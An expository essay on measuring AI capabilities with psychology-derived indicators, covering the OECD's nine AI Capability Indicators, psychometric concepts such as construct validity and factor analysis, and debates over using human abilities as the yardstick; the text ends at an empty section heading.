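# Measuring AI capabilities against human abilities with indicators drawn from psychology

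## Constructs, tests and indicators

Several organisations now describe what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do in the categories that psychologists use for people, such as language, reasoning, memory and social interaction. They want measures that people outside computer science can understand and compare with what people do at school or at work. The fullest set comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that has tested 15-year-olds for 25 years in its PISA programme. In June 2025 it published nine AI Capability Indicators as a beta, a trial version open to criticism. Other groups have built a single score modelled on intelligence tests and a set of scales for rating what tasks require. All of these measures draw on psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with measurement.

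Researchers usually report an AI system's performance as its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks. The benchmark MMLU-Pro has over 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, including law, engineering and health, according to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024). To make it harder than an older benchmark, MMLU, its designers added questions that need more reasoning and raised the number of answer options from four to ten, so that blind guessing earns a score of only about 0.1 (*MMLU-Pro*, 2024). OpenAI's model o1, from 2024, scored 0.893. In the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, the indicator team says nobody really knows whether that score means o1 is ready for use throughout the economy, or which human abilities the model can replicate. The score gives an official very little help in judging whether such a system could negotiate a contract or keep order in a classroom.

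One problem with benchmark scores is that they are often averages. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. Nobody can estimate from that average the model's chance of answering a particular AIME question correctly, even one that is plainly easy or hard, and the figure is a poor guide to results on other mathematics benchmarks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives reasons to doubt the average itself: a model may have met the questions during training, the answer key may contain mistakes, and changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift the result considerably. Kearns argues that users care whether a system can do mathematics, which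 a benchmark only helps to estimate.

The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* uses two words for what one would like to estimate. "Ability" refers to the basic types of things that humans can do, and "capability" to the basic types of things that AI can do. Reasoning is therefore an ability in a person and a capability in a machine. Tiling a roof is a task, not an ability or a capability, and it calls on several abilities at once. Using separate words lets people compare a person with a machine without assuming that both work in the same way.

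### From a construct to an indicator

Psychologists faced this problem before language models existed. They cannot observe a person's reasoning or memory directly, so they infer it from behaviour on a test. They call a quality inferred in this way a construct. Lumen Learning's *Foundational Concepts*, a textbook chapter on testing, adds that a construct typically has no single physical manifestation; people do not express intelligence, for example, in any one act.

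Working memory, for example, is the ability to hold a small amount of information in mind and use it, as when adding two prices without paper. A common test is digit span, and *Long-term memory predictors of adult language learning* describes a typical session. The researcher first reads out three digits in a flat voice, about one a second, and the participant repeats them. After each correct answer, the next sequence is one digit longer. After an error, the researcher reads another sequence of the same length, and the test ends after two errors in a row at one length. The score is the length of the longest sequence the participant repeated correctly.

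A backward version has the same rules, except that a participant who hears 4, 9, 2 must answer 2, 9, 4. The language-learning researchers treat only this version as a measure of working memory, because the participant has to reorder the digits as well as store them. They count plain repetition as a measure of short-term memory. *Profile of language abilities in a sample of adults with developmental disorders*, however, combines forward and backward results into one score. Even with a test this simple, researchers have to decide which construct it measures.

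Each sequence of digits is a test item, and the items together yield a raw score, say six. A six means little until it is compared with other people's scores. The publisher of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-IV), a standard intelligence test that includes digit span, collected results from a representative sample of 2,200 Americans aged 16 to 90 so that an examiner can look up where a raw score falls among them. The Wechsler tests express this position as a scaled score with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. *Sleep Disturbance and Its Association With Sluggish Cognitive Tempo and Attention* reports scores in this form. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a person with a 13 has done better than about 84 people in 100.

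The WAIS-IV then combines digit span with other subtests into a working memory composite. For a clinician the composite is the end of the chain, a single figure for one ability. An indicator does the same job for AI: it is a summary measure that reports where AI stands on one capability. (Statisticians often use the word for the other end of the chain, the observed score, and Kearns does so too. The OECD means the summary.)

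Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe a similar chain for AI benchmarks, from phenomenon to task to metric to claim. In their example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one. The claim is what the researchers conclude about mathematical reasoning from the results. In the o1 example, the official has a value for the metric, 0.893, but still needs a claim.

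### Reliability, construct validity and human baselines

Reliability is the consistency of a test's results. On a reliable test, the same person gets nearly the same score on another day, and the items agree with one another. Psychologists express reliability as a number that normally lies between 0 and 1. For WAIS-IV digit span, *Blunted Cardiovascular Reactivity Predicts Worse Performance in Working Memory Tasks* gives 0.83 for repeated testing and 0.93 for agreement among the items. The first figure implies a typical error of about 1.2 points on the scaled score, which has a standard deviation of 3 (3 × √(1 − 0.83)). Reliability can be much lower in other groups. *What Does the n-Back Task Measure as We Get Older?* reports values between 0.35 and 0.56 for middle-aged and older adults who took digit span twice. At the lower end, the typical error would be about 2.4 points.

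One way to check the consistency of an AI system's scores is to reword the instructions. The MMLU-Pro paper tried 24 styles of prompt and found that scores varied by about 2%, compared with 4 to 5% on the older MMLU. Bean and 28 other experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

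Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is meant to measure. A test can be reliable without it. A 2018 Guilford Press textbook gives the example of an extroversion test based on how loudly a person speaks. The test could measure loudness very consistently and still be bad at predicting who will make a good telemarketer. The textbook uses this example to explain why the profession stopped defining validity as a property of the test alone. The current definition, in the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* published jointly by three American professional associations, refers to "interpretations of test scores for proposed uses of tests". On this view, the same MMLU-Pro score might be a valid basis for ranking two models but a poor one for forecasting what will happen to paralegals.

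No single statistic settles construct validity. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists five kinds of evidence that bear on it, and digit span can illustrate each:

- Content: whether the items cover the construct. Digits leave out memory for places and pictures.
- Response processes: whether people do the mental work the test is meant to call for. Someone who secretly writes the digits down does not.
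- Internal structure: whether the answers form the pattern that theory predicts, with long sequences harder than short ones.
- Relations to other variables: whether digit span rises and falls with other memory tests more than with, say, vocabulary.
- Consequences: what happens when people act on the scores, for instance when a school places a child in a special class.

Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the 445 benchmark articles offered some evidence of construct validity. About a fifth did not define what they set out to measure, and nearly half of the definitions given were contested. Even a test with good evidence of validity in people may measure something else in a machine, a problem the builders of intelligence tests never had to consider.

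A human baseline is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the tasks that researchers give to an AI system. Without knowing how lawyers or school leavers do on MMLU-Pro, a reader cannot tell whether a score of 0.893 is remarkable. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's cognitive framework, requires people and machines to work under the same conditions, including the same instructions, response format and access to tools. Such baselines are often missing. Bean and colleagues found a comparison with a human baseline in 32.4% of the articles they reviewed. The audit in *HumanVQA* (2026) found a human baseline in 49 of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle both images and text, and only one of the 49 stated how much time the people had.

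### Factor analysis

The digit span example depends on the assumption that working memory is a single ability, distinct from vocabulary. Much of the evidence for such divisions comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that uses a few underlying factors to explain correlations among many test scores. A correlation of 1 between two tests means that their scores rise together in an exact linear relationship, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

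Suppose that several hundred people take four tests. In one they repeat digits backwards; in another they hear jumbled letters and put them in alphabetical order. The other two are a vocabulary test and a quiz on general knowledge. The correlations, invented for the purpose, are these:

| | Backward digits | Letter ordering | Vocabulary | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward digits | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
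| Letter ordering | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Vocabulary | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| General knowledge | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

People who do well at recalling digits backward tend to do well at ordering letters, and people with large vocabularies tend to do well in the quiz. Scores on the first pair of tests are only weakly related to scores on the second.

Factor analysis turns this impression into a model in which each test score is a factor multiplied by a number, called the test's loading, plus a remainder specific to that test. If two tests depend on the same factor, their correlation equals the product of their loadings. If both memory tests have a loading of 0.84 on one factor, the model gives a correlation of 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.70, as in the table. The same loadings on a second factor account for the correlation between vocabulary and general knowledge. The weak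 correlations of 0.20 between tests of different factors follow if the two factors correlate at about 0.29, since 0.84 × 0.29 × 0.84 is about 0.20.

A single factor could not produce these correlations, because the product of the two high ones (0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49) would then have to equal the product of two of the low ones (0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04).

With forty tests nobody can find the pattern by eye, so analysts need a rule for how many factors to keep. A common rule uses eigenvalues, which a computer calculates from the table. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the variation in scores one possible factor accounts for, and together they add up to the number of tests. For the four tests here, the eigenvalues are 2.1, 1.3, 0.3 and 0.3. The rule is to keep factors with eigenvalues above 1, because a factor below that accounts for less variation than a single test does. Two factors meet this rule,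 and together they account for 85% of the variation.

Researchers name the factors after looking at the tests that load on them, here calling one "working memory" and the other "knowledge". A researcher who had left out both memory tests would have found no memory factor. The result also depends on who takes the tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treated 19 language models as the test-takers and five benchmarks as the tests, and applied the same rule with a closely related method. The first eigenvalue was 4.50 out of a possible 5 and the next only 0.35, so a single factor remained. This is weak evidence about the nature of machine intelligence. Krakauer points out that developers design each model to improve on the last, so scores on all the benchmarks rise together from early models to late ones, which pushes up all the correlations. Kearns, using a different collection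 of results, found that the dominant factor mostly tracked model size.

The evidence for people is much deeper. According to Krakauer, Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that scores on very different mental tests correlate positively, and proposed a general intelligence to explain this. Even the unrelated pairs in the table above correlate positively. Later researchers found broad abilities below that general level and narrow ones below those. The best-known model of this hierarchy is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes as chiefly a synthesis of more than a century of factor analysis.

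### Three ways to produce an indicator

Builders of AI indicators have taken three routes from evidence to a summary.

Experts can describe a series of levels for each capability, from easy to hard, and use whatever evidence exists to decide which level fits current AI. This works even where nobody has built a proper test, as in much of social interaction and creativity, but a different panel might reach a different decision. The OECD produced its nine indicators this way, with five levels each and help from more than 50 experts.

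Some researchers give AI systems tests adapted from those psychologists give to people, and count the correct answers. This measures performance directly, without anyone having to estimate it, but the result is only as good as the construct validity of tests originally designed for people. Hendrycks and colleagues use a battery based on CHC theory to produce a percentage score for progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches a well-educated adult.

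*Raters score tasks by what they demand.* For each task, a rater decides how much of each ability it requires, which is its demand level. Researchers then find the highest level at which a system succeeds. A system that handles reasoning demands up to level 3 will probably fail a task at level 4, whatever its average on a benchmark. ADeLe (annotated demand levels), developed by Zhou and colleagues, is an example of this approach. Their paper has since appeared in *Nature*, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*.

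In practice the approaches overlap. The OECD's experts rely on benchmark results where they can get them, and Zhou and colleagues use a language model to rate thousands of questions against human-written rubrics, then test AI systems on those questions. The projects disagree more about which human constructs are worth applying to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues test working memory by asking AI systems to recall short sequences of digits, much as an examiner asks a person, while Zhou and colleagues consider working memory "not very insightful" for AI.

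## Why human abilities are used as the benchmark

Comparing AI with people is only one way to describe what it can do. Computer scientists report scores on test sets, and economists examine which of a job's tasks a machine could take over. The OECD chose human abilities instead, as did Hendrycks and colleagues. "Yardstick" is a clearer word than "benchmark" for this use of human abilities, since "benchmark" already has another meaning in AI research. Supporters have five main arguments for the human yardstick. Some justify describing AI in human categories, and others justify the stronger claim that human performance should be the standard.

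### Familiar terms and a stable scale

Most adults know roughly what it takes to follow a conversation or plan a journey, but a benchmark score like o1's 0.893 means little to them. The OECD concludes that reports on AI for policy makers should use the language of abilities. It contrasts its indicators with Stanford University's AI Index, a review of the field that discusses capabilities only through benchmark results.

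But familiar words create expectations. A person who can summarise a court judgment can almost certainly count its pages, so a minister who hears that a system summarises like a lawyer may assume the system can count pages too, although nobody has checked. The argument therefore holds only if each rating comes with a plain description of what the system can do. The OECD's scales describe every level in words.

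Human abilities also change slowly, while AI can quickly overtake a benchmark. The OECD therefore expects a scale that runs up to full human ability to stay informative until AI surpasses the whole human range. However, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo writes that a person's abilities are stable for much of adult life but that technology is changing some of them. For instance, people remember fewer facts now that they can look them up. He also thinks examiners should let people use their normal tools, as many mathematics exams allow calculators. On that view, the human benchmark changes whenever those tools, including AI, improve.

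The argument still holds if evaluators test people without such aids, since unaided abilities surely change far more slowly than AI does. But the test items have to change even though the construct stays fixed. Hernández-Orallo's *AI Evaluation* (2014) explains that examiners would have to keep revising a battery of intelligence tests as AI systems learned to pass it, just as websites keep revising the puzzles that distinguish people from programs.

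### Abilities or work tasks

Governments and schools already describe jobs and curricula partly in terms of human abilities and skills. O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, lists the tasks and skill requirements of occupations, and the European classification ESCO covers about 3,000 occupations and 13,500 skills. If researchers describe AI in similar terms, analysts can compare it with what a job requires or a school teaches. The OECD published such a comparison for occupations in 2026. Elliott, the manager of the project behind the indicators, writes in *Building an assessment of artificial intelligence capabilities* that education was the project's main motive. Officials who decide what to teach need to know which parts of an ability are still well beyond AI.

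However, existing lists of human abilities tend to leave out those that all healthy adults have, such as seeing and using common sense, because they hardly distinguish one worker from another. AI systems may lack these abilities. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021) suggests assessing them with tests from research on animals, young children and people with brain damage.

Another argument for using human abilities is that a handful of them is easier to follow than the thousands of tasks in a modern economy. Here the OECD team differs from most economists who study automation, who analyse tasks. Révai, Staneva and Baret, OECD analysts who wrote the opening chapter of the 2021 volume, trace the task-based approach to a 2003 paper by Autor, Levy and Murnane. The three economists held that machines could replace workers only in tasks with exact, predictable procedures. Later,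 as computers began to translate texts and drive cars, Frey and Osborne asked which tasks computers still could not do. They had AI researchers label 70 occupations as automatable or not, and related the labels to nine O*NET variables, such as how much originality a job requires. They then used that relationship to estimate a probability of automation for all 700 or so occupations.

Révai and colleagues find several faults in studies of this kind. Raters often work from one-line descriptions that give little idea of how hard a task is. Rating an entire job lumps together tasks that AI can and cannot do, and it requires knowledge of both AI and job design, which in their view no expert combines. Many studies also do not explain who the experts were or how they arrived at their ratings, though a study of capabilities could be just as poorly reported.

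The OECD's 2025 framework adds two objections to using tasks as the unit of analysis. First, a list of thousands or tens of thousands of tasks is too long for anyone to take in, whereas there are relatively few basic capabilities. Second, most tasks mix several abilities, which a given AI technique may affect quite differently. If a robot fails to tile a roof, for example, the failure alone does not show which capability it lacks.

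Success at one task may also reveal little about success at another. Hernández-Orallo gives the example that computers surpassed the best human chess players in the late 1990s but needed another 20 years and a completely different method to master Go.

The economists' best reply is that employers automate tasks. A firm wants a correct invoice, and it cannot tell from an AI system's reasoning rating whether it will get one. Elliott concedes much of this. An AI system may have every capability a task needs and still fail because it cannot combine them, and only a test of the whole task will show that failure.

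Economists have also been correcting weaknesses in their own method. Two studies supported by the OECD used PIAAC, its Survey of Adult Skills, to look at what individual workers do, since two people with the same job title may have quite different duties. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) combines a language model's ratings of tasks with British workers' reports of how important each task is in their job to estimate the share of a job's activities in which a language model would bring a gain over existing tools. Experts don't have to judge whole occupations, and using a language model makes it practical to rate thousands of tasks, though results for that many tasks are still hard to read.

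Tasks also fit better with economic theory than capabilities do. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and jobs*, which takes a task-based approach, distinguishes three effects: AI displaces some labour, raises the demand for labour by making it more productive, and creates new tasks for people. Neither a list of capabilities nor a task-based measure of exposure can show which effect will dominate, and the ILO, the United Nations agency for labour, warns against reading the exposure measures as forecasts of job losses.

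The economists' reply is convincing for questions about existing jobs. Capabilities are more useful when the tasks do not exist yet, as with future occupations or the work that today's pupils will do in 20 years. They also allow AI specialists to judge the technology while other people judge what jobs require. Elliott concludes that a complete assessment needs tests of both capabilities and tasks.

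### The comparison with general intelligence

The last argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hendrycks and colleagues call humans "the only existing example of general intelligence" and conclude that a definition of AGI must start from human cognition. The OECD likewise suggests that reaching level 5, the top level, on all nine of its scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. It considers this easier to apply than Google DeepMind's earlier definition of superhuman AGI as a system that outperforms all humans at all tasks. Separate scales can also show that a system has reached the top level in one domain but is far from it in another.

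If AGI means AI that matches people, then measuring it requires comparing it with people. That definition does not imply that human intelligence is general in any deeper sense. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, denies that it is. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. Fit people tend to do well at running, swimming and sit-ups, so a factor analysis would find a general factor of fitness, but even the fittest person could not survive on Venus. Intelligence tests have a similar bias because they contain only tasks that people can do.

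Some results from psychology support Chollet. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map. When experimenters asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. The two problems are stated in almost the same way, but only finding a short route resembles a problem our ancestors had to solve.

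Chollet rejects the idea that human intelligence is fully general, but he still thinks AI researchers should measure their systems against it. Any measure of intelligence has to apply to some range of tasks, he argues, and the tasks that matter to people are the only range researchers can currently assess meaningfully.

### What the human yardstick may miss

Psychologists worked out their lists of abilities by studying people, and machines may divide up differently. Two unrelated processes can count as one ability, Hernández-Orallo points out, simply because they are correlated in humans. The 2021 OECD volume notes that human taxonomies barely cover some things AI does, such as identifying the language of a text or generating realistic images. (Whether a given test measures the same construct in people and in machines is a further question, known as measurement invariance.)

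Defenders of human benchmarks can add abilities to the lists, and they can argue that the lists suit their purpose. A government that wants to know which human work AI could do can safely ignore AI capabilities that are irrelevant to that work. This argument is weaker for assessing the dangers of AI, because a system could do harm through a capability that no person has and no scale of human abilities includes.

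The scales also have a ceiling at level 5, where an AI system matches all aspects of a human ability. Two systems at that level get the same rating even if one is far stronger. The height of the ceiling depends on which people set it, and the OECD acknowledges that some of its scales refer to average performance and others to experts.

The OECD distinguishes two ways of exceeding people. A *quantitatively* superhuman system does something that people can do, but faster, more accurately or with more data. For example, Google Search finds documents that mention a certain word, which a librarian could also do, but much more slowly. The OECD puts such retrieval at level 1, the lowest, because its levels reflect how hard a problem has been for AI. A *qualitatively* superhuman system does something that people cannot do at all. Chollet observes that people pack shapes well in two dimensions, less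 well in three and effectively not at all in four. A system that could pack four-dimensional shapes as easily as a person packs a suitcase would be qualitatively superhuman.

The boundary of human ability is not entirely firm, because it depends on the tools and time people are allowed. A mathematician with a pencil and plenty of time, for example, could work out some four-dimensional packings by algebra. The OECD's scales currently stop at human ability, though the OECD says future versions may go beyond it. For a while it could reasonably regard this as a distant concern, but its published ratings date from November 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

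A more immediate danger is that readers will take a human-level score as proof of human-like competence. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of fewer than 1,000 lines to take IQ tests. According to Hernández-Orallo, it averaged about 96 on 12 tests, close to the human average of 100. It scored 112.5 on one test and 59 on another. The program identified which of a few familiar question types it had been given and ran a routine written for that type. Sanghi and Dowe said it was not intelligent.

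*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, points out that examiners assume the test-taker is more than a collection of special-purpose procedures for answering common test questions. This assumption is true of every human but may be false of a computer.

Chollet makes the same point about games. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, which is evidence of an ability to learn other things. This inference fails for machines. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found ways within days to beat it reliably.

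One remedy is to keep the test secret. After IBM's Watson won a television quiz, Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, proposed giving computers a set of intelligence tests of a kind their programmers had never seen. Sanghi and Dowe's program would have failed such tests. Hernández-Orallo replies that examiners would be tempted to pick tests that are hard for machines, and that nobody has shown the items measure the same ability in machines as in people.

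The OECD answers this objection differently. It uses human abilities to organise its description of AI, but it only occasionally relies on tests made for people, and values them mainly as inspiration for new ones. It warned in its 2021 volume that human tests can mislead, and it places AI at a given level only if performance is robust and reliable. The objection therefore has less force against the OECD than against a project that gives AI systems questions adapted from human intelligence tests. It still applies, however, because most readers will see only the final rating.

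### Measuring intelligence without reference to humans

Some researchers have tried to measure cognitive abilities without using humans as the benchmark. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues developed *universal psychometrics*, which *A short note on estimating intelligence from user profiles* (2013) defines as the evaluation of cognitive abilities in any kind of subject, including people, animals and machines. In an ordinary IQ test, the difficulty of a question depends on how many people get it wrong. Hernández-Orallo wants to derive difficulty from the problem itself, without testing people, by using algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For example, the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 is simpler than 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 because a program that lists even numbers is shorter than one that lists primes.

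Legg and Hutter apply the idea to intelligence as a whole in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define a system's intelligence as a weighted sum of its performance over all environments that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the system, μ is an environment, such as a game, and V is the system's expected reward there. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Simple environments therefore count most, but a system has to do well in a great many of them to get a high score.

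A measure like this has no ceiling at the human level and does not favour humans. But no general procedure can compute K, so researchers rely on estimates, such as the test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). K also depends on the choice of reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a different choice can change which of two systems ranks as more intelligent, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent systems. The result is also a single number, which would be even less informative to a school or an employer than a score on MMLU-Pro.

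Chollet rejects any such absolute scale. He and Hernández-Orallo both discuss the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that all methods do equally well on average when every possible problem has equal weight. They agree that some problems arise more often than others in the real world, but disagree about which problems should count. Universal intelligence gives more weight to simple environments, while Chollet wants to start from the tasks that matter to people.

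Chollet would change what researchers measure. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much it has practised and how different the new situations are from those it practised on. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can increase it by adding data. For example, a program could use a huge table that lists game situations with a good move for each, and look up the situation closest to the current one. With enough entries it could play any video game well, but it would be useless at anything else.

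Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles on grids. To make the comparison between humans and AI fair, the puzzles assume only knowledge that humans seem to be born with, such as basic number and geometry and the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. They use no words or learned symbols. Chollet's definition of intelligence does not mention people, but the test based on it depends heavily on an account of the human mind.

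This approach addresses the problem of the IQ-test program, since a system earns no credit for knowledge that its programmers put in. But evaluators need to know what a system started with and what it trained on, which is hard to establish for a commercial model when the developer keeps its training data secret. Chollet accepts that performance on a task is the right measure when that task is all one wants done. A firm that needs its invoices processed, for example, has no reason to care how many examples the software learned from. Efficiency does matter to an education ministry planning for the next 20 years, because a system that learns efficiently could soon take on work that nobody has yet trained it to do.

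## Choosing which human abilities to measure

There is no agreed list of human abilities. Psychologists, job analysts and AI researchers have their own lists, and the developers of AI indicators have borrowed from several. Before writing any scales, the OECD asked specialists to survey the existing lists and tests, and published their chapters in its 2021 volume.

### Abilities inferred from test scores

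The oldest lists of human abilities come from factor analysis. In the 2021 volume, Patrick Kyllonen, of the American testing organisation ETS, describes how this work led to CHC theory. Charles Spearman derived his general factor mostly from tests that sampled schoolwork. In 1938 Louis Thurstone reported on a wider range of tests, taken by a larger group of college students. He found narrower factors, including word fluency, spatial visualisation and associative memory. Later researchers showed that both men could be right, because a score can depend on a general factor and a narrow one.

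In 1966 John Horn and Raymond Cattell separated fluid from crystallised intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, such as finding the rule behind a series of shapes. Crystallised intelligence is knowledge absorbed from one's culture, typically measured with vocabulary tests. People with more of one usually have more of the other, but fluid intelligence peaks at an earlier age. John Carroll reanalysed 460 sets of test data and in 1993 arranged the results in three levels, with general intelligence at the top, eight broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. Fluid intelligence, for example, is a broad ability that includes narrow ones such as induction and quantitative reasoning. In 2001 CHC theory combined Carroll's model with Horn and Cattell's.

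Choosing which abilities to list takes judgement as well as statistics. Carroll had to judge which factors from different studies were the same ability. The list also depends on which tests are available. During the Second World War, psychologists in the US Army Air Force wrote tests for every mental function they could think of, including foresight and mechanics, and J. P. Guilford later added many tests of creativity. Wendy Johnson, who helped to develop a rival model built on verbal, perceptual and image-rotation factors, accepts that its divisions of the mind are no more natural than Carroll's, because the factors an analysis can find are limited by what researchers put into it.

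Researchers differ even on the number of broad abilities in CHC theory. In the OECD volume, Hernández-Orallo lists ten and Kyllonen lists sixteen, with smell and touch among the extras. Some critics think the evidence supports fewer than the theory's users report. The general factor accounts for 30 to 70% of the differences between people on any test, which limits how much the broad abilities can explain. But teachers and school psychologists like a long list because it seems to give a fuller picture of a pupil, and CHC theory has close ties to a commercial test battery, the Woodcock-Johnson.

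### Abilities needed at work and with other people

The O*NET database rates more than 950 occupations on 52 abilities. For each occupation, eight analysts judge how important each ability is and what level the work requires. According to Kyllonen, the cognitive abilities on the list, such as deductive reasoning, memorisation and originality, largely match those in CHC theory. The rest are physical, psychomotor (to do with controlled movement) or sensory. Carroll left movement out of his survey because he was studying cognition, but a list that describes jobs can hardly omit it.

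O*NET's ability ratings do not cover emotional intelligence or collaboration, and Kyllonen proposes adding both to any list used for AI. When researchers gave people emotional tests alongside conventional ones, they found a separate broad factor, which is the usual kind of evidence for a distinct ability. In one typical question, a man who has always been able to figure out appliances cannot get his new phone to work, and the test-taker chooses what he is most likely feeling. For collaboration, Kyllonen cites a study in which some teams did better than others on a wide range of tasks, from brainstorming to planning a shopping trip, regardless of how well their members did alone. He was not sure anyone could set up such a test for a machine.

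Lists of social and emotional skills are much less settled than lists of cognitive abilities. Filip De Fruyt, a psychologist who reviews them in the same volume, found that some contain only a few skills and one uses more than 160 terms. He blames the jingle-jangle fallacy, in which one name covers different skills (jingle) or one skill goes by different names (jangle). For example, "grit", meaning perseverance and passion in pursuing long-term goals, became popular in education, but later studies found that it was much the same as conscientiousness, a personality trait that psychologists had measured for years.

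De Fruyt sorts the skills into five groups: collaboration, engaging with others, emotion regulation, task performance and open-mindedness. These correspond to the "Big Five" personality dimensions used in psychology. The skills suit AI less well, because many of them concern how a person typically behaves rather than how well the person can behave. For example, someone may be able to comfort a colleague but seldom do it. An indicator of capability needs evidence of what a system can do, so Kyllonen would accept only tests of performance, not ratings of character.

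### Lists from AI research

AI researchers tend to divide their field by the functions they are trying to build. A standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig covers topics including problem solving, planning, learning and perception. Many of these functions resemble human abilities, but the OECD warns that the match is not exact and that the categories depend heavily on the techniques in use. The categories may therefore need revising when the techniques change.

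In 2019 Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold tried to combine the traditions. Hernández-Orallo explains that they started with human abilities from Thurstone and CHC theory, topics from research on animal minds, the main areas covered by a leading AI journal, and two lists that AI researchers had proposed for general intelligence. They merged synonyms and related terms, but kept two abilities separate if a natural or artificial system could conceivably master one and fail at the other. This left 14 abilities, including memory processes, visual processing and sensorimotor interaction. They left out processing speed, a broad factor in CHC theory, because they did not regard it as an ability.

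Their rule can give a different answer from factor analysis. Arithmetic and language tend to go together in people, so a factor analyst has some reason to put them under a common factor. A pocket calculator does arithmetic and understands nothing, so Hernández-Orallo and Vold's rule keeps them apart. For a list meant to cover machines theirs is the better rule, although it relies on imagination where factor analysis relies on data. (Whether AI systems' scores show the same factors as people's is a separate question.)

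### How the OECD reached nine domains

The OECD concluded from its survey that no single tradition was enough. It wanted to cover the full range of human abilities relevant to work and life, along with the basic ones that lists of human skills often omit. Its nine domains are:

- *Language*: understanding and producing speech and text.
- *Social interaction*: noticing social cues, interpreting them and responding appropriately.
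- *Problem solving*: reasoning in several steps, for instance to predict or explain something.
- *Creativity*: producing things that are valuable, new and surprising.
- *Metacognition and critical thinking*: monitoring one's own reasoning, judging how likely one is to be right and picking out relevant information.
- *Knowledge, learning and memory*: acquiring information, storing it and retrieving it.
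- *Vision*: interpreting scenes and objects, including unfamiliar ones, under varied conditions.
- *Manipulation*: handling objects.
- *Robotic intelligence*: moving around and carrying out varied tasks independently in a physical environment.

Only some of these domains come from human psychology, although the OECD describes them as derived from it. Metacognition is a psychologist's category, but computer vision and robotic manipulation are established fields of AI research, and "robotic intelligence" is not a term used for people. The list of nine domains is a matter of expert judgement. In its account of its method, the OECD mentions no factor analysis or other calculation that produces that number. Specialists wrote the scale for each domain. Some of them had also contributed to the 2021 survey, including Kyllonen, who worked on problem solving with the computer scientist Kenneth Forbus,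 and Hernández-Orallo, who worked on metacognition. Some of the outside reviewers then considered whether the framework was comprehensive.

The indicators cover vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence mainly because of the project's purpose. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, the OECD's web page for the project, the aim is to find out which of the things people can do will still be beyond AI and robots some decades from now. Indicators that left out vision and manipulation could not answer that question for a nurse or a bricklayer. When the OECD compared its indicators with occupations in 2026, it found some occupations most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others more exposed to robotics and machine vision.

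Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, left out motor skills and touch because they wanted to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". That choice is defensible for a definition of general intelligence, but the line between mind and hardware is hard to draw, since a task like folding laundry takes more than a good gripper. Elena Messina's manipulation scale for the OECD includes the perception that guides a movement and the thinking needed to plan and adjust it. In 2021 Hernández-Orallo observed that robots had been cleaning floors in homes for some time, but none could properly clear a table full of objects.

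The OECD also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness. It published the draft in its technical report but left it out of the beta release, and did not explain why in its summary of the report. One likely reason is that the other nine scales describe things an evaluator can, at least in principle, watch a system do. Consciousness, in the sense of having experiences at all, is harder to observe, because a system could describe pain convincingly just from having learned from human descriptions of it. It would also be hard to say how much consciousness a job requires, so the scale would add little to a comparison with occupations. The draft has caused some confusion about the number of indicators. Bortolaso (2025), in *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*, a summary on a European Union website, counts ten, but the OECD still used nine in its 2026 work on occupations.

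### Four lists compared

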